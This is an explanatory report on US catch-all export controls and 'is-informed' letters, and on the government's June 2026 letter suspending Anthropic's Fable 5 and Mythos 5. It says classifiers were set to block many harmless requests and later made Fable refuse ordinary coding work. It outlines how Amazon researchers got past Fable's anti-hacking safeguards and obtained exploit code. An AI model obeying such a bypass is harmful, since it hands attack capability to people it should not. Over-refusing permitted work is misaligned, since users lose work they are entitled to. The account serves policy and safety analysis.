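# Export-control letters as a precedent for government review of AI models before release

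## What is a catch-all export control, and what does an "is-informed" letter do?

An export control is a law that requires a company to get the government's permission, usually a license, before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Most export controls apply to a published list of sensitive items, but a catch-all control covers unlisted items when their end use or end user is dangerous. The US Commerce Department can apply a catch-all control to a single company through an is-informed letter, which tells the company that specified exports now need a license. The name is the department's shorthand for clauses that bind a person once the government has informed them that they need a license.

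Is-informed letters grew from an effort to keep ordinary goods out of nuclear, chemical and missile programs. In June 2026 the department sent one about two AI models built by Anthropic, a US developer, which made export law a possible precedent for government review of AI models before release. Its strength as a precedent depends first on what the letters are, which a few short paragraphs of regulation mostly define.

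### What a list misses

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs US export controls on "dual-use" items, which are civilian goods and technology with military uses. Its rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), whose legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). An exporter starts with the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a classification number and one or more reasons for control. The exporter checks those reasons against the destination country to see whether the sale needs a license. If it does, and no published exception covers the sale, the exporter must apply for one. Many entries reflect agreements with other governments, such as the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

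Items that fall under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) but aren't on the Commerce Control List are labeled EAR99. In *"Catch All" Controls*, a speech he gave as a senior export policy analyst at the Commerce Department, Nilsson (2000) said these items made up more than 95 percent of US exports.

A control list sorts items by capability. This works for an advanced aircraft navigation system but not for an ordinary pump, which a chemical weapons plant needs as much as a dairy does. Listing every pump would require every pump maker to go through licensing because of a few bad customers. Nilsson traced official worry about this gap to the 1970s, and the first American catch-all, which covered goods bound for nuclear uses, to the early 1980s. Then, in the years before the Gulf War and during it, US officials discovered that Iraq had used low-level dual-use goods to make chemical and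 biological weapons and missiles. Meanwhile, the number of licenses the department processed fell from 175,000 in 1980 to fewer than 13,000 in 1999, after the government lifted many controls at the end of the Cold War.

The White House responded with the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which it announced on December 13, 1990, in *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater* (Fitzwater, 1990). The initiative put worldwide controls on 50 chemicals that can be used to make chemical weapons. It required exporters to seek licenses for anything that might relate to the development of missiles or of chemical and biological weapons, as they already had to for nuclear weapons, and it set penalties for US citizens who knowingly took part in such programs. The administration planned to have the package in force by February 16, 1991. The statement also promised exporters faster and more predictable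 decisions on ordinary licenses, so the government was trying to reassure business while widening its controls.

The catch-all controls are now collected in Part 744 of the EAR and have expanded well beyond weapons of mass destruction. One section covers military end uses in China, Venezuela and several other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) added military-intelligence uses and users, and its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) extended the approach to supercomputers and chip manufacturing. The newest amendment, the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), came out in November and restricts exports to overseas data centers that remotely supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

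### Three ways to need a license

In the simplest case, an item needs an export license because it is on the control list and is going to a destination that requires one. An exporter can work this out from the published text.

An exporter can also need a license for any item if it knows of a forbidden end use. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, which officials may infer from a company's conscious disregard or willful avoidance of the facts. BIS gives exporters a set of "red flags" to look out for. Nilsson's example was a small bakery that orders a high-performance computer. A seller who fills that order without asking questions cannot later claim that it didn't know.

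The remaining route is for BIS to inform the exporter. According to Nilsson, the "informed" process was a response to exporters who complained, when the catch-alls first took effect, that they could not tell which buyers and uses worried the government. He called it in essence a subset of the "know" rule. On that view, a letter adds no new duty, but passes on what the government knows and so triggers the exporter's existing duty.

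Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's current *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, an exporter who knows that a product will go to a Chinese military user needs a license under the "know" rule only if the product appears in a published supplement. A letter, by contrast, can cover "any item". So a company could know everything about its customer and still need no license under this section until a letter arrives, imposing a requirement that the company could not have found in any published rule.

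Congress put the power into statute in 2018 with the Export Control Reform Act. The functions the act assigns include processes to inform persons "individually by specific notice" that an export needs a license. The test of risk comes from Bureau of Industry and Security regulations, not from that provision. A separate section on emerging technologies provides for interim controls, "such as by informing a person" of a license requirement.

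### Inside an is-informed clause

The clause on nuclear uses, section 744.2(b), follows the standard pattern. It is four sentences long in *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses*, the rule as published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, an official well below the Secretary of Commerce, may give specific notice to a company or direct someone else to give it. The notice may cover one export or a class of items going to a certain end user. It may also cover a reexport (a shipment from one foreign country to another) or a transfer within a foreign country.

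The notice is based on "an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to" one of the nuclear activities that the section describes. The clause sets no probability threshold for "unacceptable" and does not require evidence that the buyer has done anything wrong. It also does not give the company a chance to reply before the notice becomes binding. The 2003 text of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule based the notice on what "BIS has determined", while the present wording refers only to the risk. The practical difference may be small, but a company could at least ask about an explicit determination.

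Notice can be oral, so a telephone call can impose a license requirement. A written version signed by the Deputy Assistant Secretary must follow within two working days.

The clause has no waiting period. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Conforming Changes to Certain End-User/End-Use Based Controls in the EAR* (2008), a company that receives notice while a shipment is in transit must stop and obtain a license before going any further. The only public comment on the proposal called this provision unnecessary. BIS replied that existing rules did not make clear whether a company could apply for a license after the goods had shipped. BIS's *General provisions* for Part 744 now apply the in-transit rule to nine is-informed clauses.

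The notice binds only the company that receives it. A competitor can keep selling the same product to the same customer, unless it knows enough about the end use to need a license under the "know" rule. Under the last sentence of the clause, a company must obey that rule even if it has not received a letter.

Other sections differ from this pattern in ways that affect how far a letter can go. The clause on the activities of US persons, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, can apply without a controlled item.

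| Section of the EAR | Ground for the notice | What the notice can reach | Who may give it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 744.2(b), nuclear uses | Unacceptable risk of nuclear use or diversion | A specific export, or specified items to a certain end user | Deputy Assistant Secretary, or someone at that official's direction |
| 744.6(c), activities of US persons | The activity "could involve" support for weapons programs or military intelligence | Services, financing and other support, even where no item falls under the EAR | Same |
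| 744.21(b), military uses | Unacceptable risk of military use in seven named countries, or by their military users anywhere | Specific exports of any item | Same |
| 744.22(b), military-intelligence uses | Unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use in six named countries and others such as Iran and North Korea, or by their military-intelligence users anywhere | Specific exports of any item under the EAR | No official named |

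The rule in the last row, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, has the fewest procedural requirements. It allows individual notice but doesn't specify who may give it or require a written notice to follow an oral one. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the rule is also one of two authorities behind the June 2026 letter, which the Secretary of Commerce signed himself.

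In the 2008 rule, BIS conceded that its weapons catch-alls apply to every item under the EAR, but argued that they are narrow because the exporter's "knowledge" triggers them. This is a fair defense of the "know" rule. It is a much weaker defense of the letters, because a company that receives one need not know anything about the end use beyond what BIS has told it.

A company that receives a letter may still apply for a license, and BIS's processing rules require the government to resolve the application, or refer it to the President, within 90 calendar days of registration. According to Nilsson, other departments take part in the review, most often Defense, Energy and State. The applicant's chances depend on which section applies. The government reviews nuclear applications against published factors, including whether the item suits the stated use, whether the buyer has a record of clandestine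 procurement, and what intelligence reports show about the importing country's intentions. Applications under the military-intelligence section face a presumption of denial, and the applicant must also hand over everything it knows about the military-intelligence use or user. Because of that presumption, a letter under this section will often have the same effect as a ban, though it is not formally one.

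### Letters that warn and letters that bind

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends companies several kinds of letter, only one of which creates a license requirement. Its *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* explains the differences between them. BIS issued the guidance in July 2024, when it was trying to stop American components from reaching Russia through third countries.

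A supplier-list letter names foreign firms that, according to commercial trade data, have been sending sensitive goods on to Russia. The recipient may never have dealt with these firms, but is expected to check for red flags before doing so. A red-flag letter is more specific. In it, BIS tells a company that one of its own customers may have illegally passed on the same type of item the company previously sold to that customer. The guidance also describes Project Guardian requests, in which BIS asks a firm to watch for a particular buyer or product inquiry, refuse or suspend the order, and call the local enforcement office.

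After a red-flag letter, a company can investigate and, if it finds a satisfactory explanation, record its reasoning and ship without a license. An is-informed letter requires the company to get a license for anything the letter covers, whatever its own investigation finds. Shipping without one violates the EAR and can bring administrative or criminal penalties. Each is-informed letter specifies which items or activities it covers, how BIS will review license applications and how to submit them.

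The warnings still have legal weight because of the "know" rule. A company that has read a red-flag letter will find it hard to deny that it was aware of a high probability of diversion. If it goes ahead without resolving the flag, BIS treats that as an aggravating factor in any later penalty.

Few of the letters BIS sends companies about export controls are public. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Suggests Exporters Use New Screening Database to Minimize Russia Risks* (2024) reported that BIS had named nearly 700 foreign suppliers in letters to companies, and that a spokesperson declined to comment on why the agency had not published the list. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that the government does not publish is-informed letters either, and that they often come before wider, public restrictions on the same parties.

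Publicly listing a firm is slower than sending an is-informed letter and has more safeguards. A committee from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury must decide whether to add a foreign firm to BIS's published list of military end users, and the firm can later ask the committee to remove it. The is-informed clause in the same section doesn't require a committee decision or give the company that receives a letter a comparable procedure for asking BIS to withdraw the letter.

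### The European version

The European Union has the same device. Under Article 4 of *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), an exporter needs authorization for an unlisted dual-use item once the competent authority informs the exporter that the item is or may be intended for certain uses. These include weapons of mass destruction, missiles that can deliver them, and military end uses in countries under an arms embargo. The "may be intended" standard is about as easy to meet as "unacceptable risk".

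The two systems differ more in what they require of an exporter the government has not contacted. An American company that knows of a forbidden end use must apply for a license. A European company must instead notify its national authority, which then decides whether the export needs authorization. Member states may extend this duty to exporters who only have "grounds for suspecting" such a use. Fifteen have done so, along with two of Belgium's three regions, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026); Germany, France and the Netherlands have not. A machine-tool maker in Milan must therefore act on a suspicion, while a competitor in Munich need not. The EU publishes a table of these differences, so both firms can look up which rule applies to them.

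### Discretionary triggers and fixed criteria

The control list and the letter illustrate two ways of deciding when the government steps in. The list is an example of a fixed criterion, a published test, such as a number or a defined capability, that a developer can use to determine in advance whether review applies. The letter is an example of a discretionary trigger, under which review or restriction begins when an official decides that a particular case warrants it.

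Airport security uses both fixed criteria and discretionary triggers. The limit on liquids in hand luggage is a fixed criterion, and travelers can check their bottles against it at home. An officer's decision to search a particular passenger's bag is a discretionary trigger. Passengers can't predict it, including smugglers who have kept to the liquids limit.

The "know" rule falls between the two. It contains no number, and two careful exporters might read the same facts differently, but the exporter applies it and no official has to act first.

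Pre-release review of AI, in which a government examines a model before its developer offers it to the public, could use either kind of trigger. A fixed trigger might be based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model or its performance on a specified test. Under a discretionary trigger, review would begin when an official judged that a particular company's model needed it.

What triggers a review is separate from how officials conduct it. The nuclear clause in Part 744 combines an open-ended trigger with published factors for judging the application that follows. A rule for AI could equally do the reverse, using a precise threshold to send every large model to officials who can then decide however they like.

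## What happened when the government sent such a letter about an AI model?

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same AI model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of vetted organizations that use it to defend software. Three days later, the Secretary of Commerce sent Anthropic an is-informed letter about both versions, and that night the company took them offline for all users worldwide. Both versions came back online on July 1. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) described the episode as the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

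### Testing, launch and a warning from Amazon

Anthropic had introduced Mythos in April but held it back from wide release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a program called Project Glasswing, the company first gave it to 12 US technology and financial firms, then to about 40 more software companies, so that they could repair their systems before attackers found the same flaws. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration later approved a list of 111 more organizations, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more.

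One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that officials considered export controls then, but held off when Anthropic cut off the company's access. The National Security Agency was reportedly still pressing for emergency controls before Fable came out. So the idea of using export law against Anthropic predated the flaw that led to the June letter.

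Fable's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests or answers that look like hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too, as a margin for error. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's staff all tested the safeguards by attacking them. They spent thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past the safeguards that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic said at launch that narrower jailbreaks were probably unavoidable.

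It is less clear whether the government approved the release. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a person close to Anthropic who said it did. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said only that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and the government had not objected.

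Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors with at least $13 billion invested, notified the company. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the danger to the financial system. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of Anthropic's rivals.

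Amazon has not confirmed the conversation and says only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, so Jassy was probably not the only person to warn them.

### Friday, June 12

Accounts differ on how much time Anthropic had to act. An administration official told Axios that officials talked to the company for hours early on Friday and tried to get it to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, citing a national security threat that it did not describe.

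Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which arrived at 5:21 pm and required Anthropic to obtain a license before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The quotation is from a copy Bloomberg obtained and described in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The requirement would last until further notice, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations.

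Lutnick's legal ground for the letter was the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. He did not explain what had created that risk. Anthropic worked out from conversations with officials that a jailbreak had prompted the letter.

Lawyers dispute whether letting someone use a model over the internet counts as an export, but Anthropic complied as though it did. On that reading, the order also applied inside the United States, because the "deemed export" rule treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there as an export to that person's country. The rule exempts permanent residents but covers, for example, a student on a visa, and it covered some of Anthropic's own researchers.

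The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Keeping the models running for Americans would have risked a violation every time a foreigner logged in. By about 10 pm, Anthropic had turned both models off for everyone, while its other models stayed available.

A chip maker that receives an is-informed letter about one Chinese customer can stop shipping to that customer and keep selling to everyone else. Anthropic could not separate its customers, so Americans also lost access to the models under an order about foreigners. The order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models too, including any who might have helped to fix the flaw.

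### How serious was the flaw?

David Sacks, co-chair of the President's council of science advisers and formerly the White House's lead AI official, gave the fullest public version of the government's case in a post on X on June 13. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reported the post. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had broken through the guardrails that separate Fable from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the administration then imposed the control "reluctantly".

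Sacks considers a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon serious almost by definition. He accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety, although it had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. He also denied any connection to the company's earlier disputes with the administration, which included a lawsuit over a Pentagon blacklisting. He presented all this as his belief after talking to people inside and outside government, so his account is partly secondhand.

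Other officials gave similar accounts anonymously. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official blamed Anthropic's reaction to the government's concerns. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic would not have received the letter if it had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. An administration official said that only one company had received a letter because no other developer's model exceeded the bar that Mythos had set.

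The government may have checked Amazon's work before it acted. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic's Fable 5*, a secondhand summary of press reports, says a White House official reported that the National Security Agency had looked at the findings and that officials felt they had "proof". It also says Amodei asked for more time and information and did not commit to withdrawing the model, a milder description than Sacks's "refused".

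Another reported reason for the order was concern that a group linked to China had gained unauthorized access to Mythos (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised the subject when they discussed the jailbreak, and that it blocks access to its products from inside China.

Anthropic described the flaw as narrow. In its statement on the day of the letter, the company said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it, and that this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It also said the government had given it only verbal evidence, though it had reviewed a report that it believed to be the basis of the order.

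Anthropic later published its own test results. Three less capable models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable: Anthropic's Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small model Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit code. If these results are right, attackers could still get everything in Amazon's report from other sources after Fable was withdrawn.

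Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions that people defending software normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic measured what the bypass had produced. Sacks was worried about what the model could do without its guardrails, and Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. Showing that weaker models can match the output in one report does not rule out that the same bypass could have produced something worse.

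Even so, officials have published no evidence that it did. Anthropic says government testers have since examined both the original and the improved safeguards, and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. The public evidence therefore favors Anthropic's description of this flaw, though nearly all of that evidence comes from Anthropic.

As for whether Anthropic refused to fix the flaw, it trained a new classifier against the technique over the following two weeks. This suggests that a fix was possible, as Sacks said, but that Anthropic could not have finished it in an afternoon. Neither side disputes that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model and that it did so only after the letter arrived.

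### Questions from outside

On Sunday, June 14, a group of cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Adobe and Nvidia, published an open letter to the administration. *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions* (Ortutay, 2026) reported more than 100 signers, while Reuters reported more than 80. The signers asked officials to lift the controls and commit to an "open, scientific and transparent process" for judging AI risks in the future.

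The signers argued that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks", and that many signers regularly used other models for security audits. They also argued that taking the best tools away from defenders was dangerous when Chinese models were only months behind. These points are in tension, because the less unusual Mythos is, the less defenders lose without it. The request for an open process does not depend on either point.

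Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15, but by the next day the talks had stalled, according to Herrera and Nolan. Officials were reportedly insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think is impossible for any current model.

On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions, which they published as Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The signers were Sam Liccardo, Ted Lieu, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin. Their questions covered five subjects:

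| Subject | What the members asked |
|---|---|
| Legal basis (questions 1 to 3) | Which authorities the department relied on; whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process for emerging technologies; what facts showed an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use |
| Technical evidence (4 and 5) | Which evaluations supported the decision and who took part in them; whether other models had the same capability, and whether the department had tested them all against the same standard |
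| Dealings with the developer (6 and 7) | When and how officials first raised their concerns; whether they had asked for a voluntary pause or fix, explained the facts and given the company a chance to respond |
| The way back (8 to 11) | The criteria for rescinding the requirement, for restoring public access and for granting a license; the timeline; who would decide |
| Other companies (12) | Whether other developers had received or would receive such letters; whether a general rule would go through public comment |

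Question 7 is central to the dispute over June 12 because a dated record of the government's contacts with Anthropic would show how much warning the company had. The members asked for answers by June 26 and offered a classified discussion if necessary. The department does not appear to have published a reply.

### How the models came back

On June 26, the day of that deadline, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again. He lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026).

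Fable 5 stayed under export control, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, became available again first. This order makes more sense if the department was mainly concerned about who could use the model than if the danger was a weakness in Fable's safeguards. The department could check a list of institutions but not Fable's public users.

Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated the risk of diversion and that appropriate safeguards were in place. But Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* noted that it wasn't clear how Anthropic had addressed the original concerns. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list of approved organizations "at any time".

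Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited a new BIS evaluation of the diversion risks and said his department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks "to analyze and approve Fable 5". He sounded more like a regulator clearing a product for sale than an export-licensing office.

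Reuters saw the withdrawal letter and described its terms in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026). Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, to report malicious activity to the government, and to work with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

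Anthropic published a more detailed set of promises the same day. It would give the government expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and would assign technical staff to help with the tests. It would quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and notify officials about them. It also offered computing power and staff for joint research, and said it would work toward a voluntary industry-wide safety standard.

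The new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. But it also makes Fable refuse harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and pass them to the less capable Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could learn it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure. On June 12 the two sides had no agreed scale for judging whether the flaw was "serious" or "narrow".

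The government gained more from the withdrawal than the return of a safer Fable. The June 12 letter covered only two models, but the commitments extend to models that Anthropic had not yet built, and the threat of a new license requirement backs them. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result an "uneasy truce" and noted that the risk of another shutdown could affect Anthropic's plans to go public.

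### What BIS told Congress

Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs BIS, testified before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14. His prepared statement (Kessler 2026, in *FY27 BIS Budget*) covers penalties, staffing and tariffs and does not mention Anthropic, but committee members brought up the case.

Kessler told them that the June letter had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). Commerce can impose a license requirement through an is-informed letter without sign-off from the other departments that review license applications, but a company that wants a license may have to satisfy several departments.

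The Treasury Secretary and the White House were involved in this case along with Commerce. But no formal procedure required the departments with relevant expertise to examine the evidence and take a position before the letter went out.

Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about Jassy's reported role, which Kessler would neither confirm nor deny. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the decision, adding that it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When Jayapal asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing group elsewhere in the Commerce Department.

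The timing is a problem for his answer. Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday and the letter reached Anthropic on Friday afternoon. If the government evaluated Amazon's finding before sending the letter, it had only about a day. Officials could also have drawn on earlier tests of the model, but then they would need to explain why they had let the launch go ahead. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers also came to regard Fable's original safeguards as extraordinarily strong.

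Kessler described the episode as a step toward objective standards for reviewing frontier (the most capable) models. Asked whether the administration would publish rules for the whole industry, he said, "I think that's going to happen" (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*).

Kessler was also open about the letter's use as leverage. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, invited developers to share their models with the government before release but did not require them to. When Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's process.

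### A fast shutdown and a negotiated return

The letter's great advantage was speed. Officials issued a binding order about a day after Jassy's warning, and the models were offline less than five hours after the letter arrived. Writing a new rule and taking public comments would have taken weeks or months, a delay that would have mattered if Fable had really been giving attackers a way into the banking system.

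The government could act this quickly partly because it did not have to show its evidence. It may have had good reasons to keep a working jailbreak secret from the public, but those reasons do not apply to Anthropic, which needed the details to fix the flaw. They also do not explain why the House members' procedural questions, such as who could restore access, have no published answer.

The formal remedy was to apply for a license, and Lutnick's letter included instructions. But applications under the military-intelligence rule he cited face a presumption of denial. Anthropic instead got its models back through talks with officials, which led first to an exemption and then to a withdrawal. The department had published no criteria for either, so another company in the same position would not know what it had to offer or how long the talks might take.

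Government testers had worked on Fable before its release, but the order came three days after the release. The tests had not ended in a decision that Anthropic could rely on, and the company could not know which later discovery would lead officials to demand a shutdown. Officials learned of the flaw on June 11, when fixing it meant taking away a product that people were already using. If they had learned of it before June 9, they could have asked for a delay while Anthropic trained the new classifier.

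## Does export-control law reach access to a model?

Export-control law probably does not cover access to a model, under either the rules in force in June 2026 or those in force now. It can cover the files that make up a model, and perhaps some of the answers a model gives. The June 12 letter went further and treated letting foreigners use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over the internet as an export of the models themselves.

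The restriction is lawful only if export law can control a model, answering a prompt counts as exporting the model, and at least one of the two provisions Lutnick cited allows a restriction on every foreign person in the world. The government has a decent argument for the first condition, but its arguments for the other two are weaker.

### Is a model an "item"?

Export controls apply to items, which the U.S. Code (2021) defines as commodities, software or technology. Technology includes information "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item". A model can be an item without being on the control list.

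A model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, are the part of it that best fits this definition. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put some weights on the control list, but the government never enforced the rule. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export controls.

But Lutnick's letter named the models, not their weights. Mayer Brown wrote that this would be the first time Commerce had treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The firm also noted that the letter did not identify any item that the models were necessary for developing, producing or using. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but the word was already there in 1996, long before systems like Fable.

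Commerce could avoid the question of what a model is necessary for by calling it software, but then the deemed-export rule might not cover sharing the weights inside the United States. That rule, BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), covers technology and source code "but not object code". Source code is the text programmers write, and object code is the version a computer executes. Weights are arguably closer to object code, since computers run them and people can't read them. If the law treats them that way, Anthropic could hand the weights to a German engineer in San Francisco without making a deemed export, though sending them to Germany would still be an export.

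### What the user receives

Under *§ 734.15* of the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), a company releases technology or source code when a foreign person inspects something that reveals it, or when the company and a foreign person exchange it in speech or writing.

When a customer in Toronto sends Fable a prompt, a server runs the model and sends back text. The weights stay on the server, and the customer doesn't see them or the model's source code or design. If a Canadian in Boston sends the same prompt to a server in the United States, the answer stays in the country too. Only the deemed-export rule could apply in that case, and it requires a release.

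Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this exchange as a release of the model's technology. The essay cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology isn't a release because it doesn't reveal the technology. Giving the customer a password doesn't obviously change that. The release rule covers anyone who uses "access information" to cause a release, but something controlled still has to reach the foreign person.

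It therefore matters a good deal what the government says Anthropic was exporting:

| Possible export | Whom a control would reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Foreign employees who handle the weights, and anyone abroad who would receive a copy | Ordinary customers never receive the weights |
| Individual answers | Foreign customers whose answers contain controlled technology | Most answers contain none |
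| Remote use of the model | Every foreign customer | BIS has long treated remote use of software as a service, not an export |

Only a control on remote use is as broad as the June letter.

### What BIS told cloud companies

BIS has considered remote use three times, in advisory opinions that answered companies' questions. In BIS (2009), a company asked about renting computing capacity to customers, who would use it to store data or run programs remotely. BIS decided that this service was not subject to the EAR. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), BIS reasoned that providing "computational capacity" is not by itself an export. This exclusion does not apply if the provider exports controlled software or technology, according to DeButts (2014).

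According to Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011), BIS took the position that only a service provider's customer could be the exporter, since the provider was merely supplying a service. In January 2011 BIS applied this reasoning to deemed exports, concluding that a provider that is not exporting its customers' data does not make a deemed export when a foreign network administrator on its staff sees that data.

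The closest case to Fable is BIS (2014), which concerned online stores whose customers use an application with all its features in the cloud and never download it. BIS again found no export of the software. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) sets out the conditions that emerged from these opinions. Foreign users must not be able to download the software and must not receive any code, license key or controlled technology.

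Fable's customers can't download the model, so the 2014 opinion appears to protect Anthropic. The Bureau of Industry and Security still lists all three opinions on its website, and Mayer Brown says companies across the industry rely on them.

The opinions are open to reasonable objections. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* observed that a foreigner who runs Photoshop on an American server uses it exactly as if it were installed at home. If the danger comes from what software can do, its location matters little. The government also has a stronger argument about models than about rented computing capacity. In the 2009 case, the customer supplied the data and chose the program. Anthropic supplies the model that writes the answer, so the company would have more difficulty arguing that any technology in the answer came from the customer.

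Anthropic might also rely on section 734.7 of the EAR, which excludes published software, a defense that Harvard Law Review describes as plausible. The exclusion covers software that a company has made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, and Anthropic has never done that with Fable's weights. But if Commerce argued that giving access to Fable releases the model, Anthropic could reply that it had released the model to the public, since the general public had access by then. The defense is much weaker for Mythos 5, which only vetted organizations could use.

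### Distillation, dangerous answers and urgency

Commerce could reply that access to a model eventually transfers the model itself. In distillation, a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers, which can transfer much of the original's ability without its weights. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek distill models. Officials reportedly feared that a China-linked group would distill Mythos. Hoefer (2026) cautions in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that this account has a single source.

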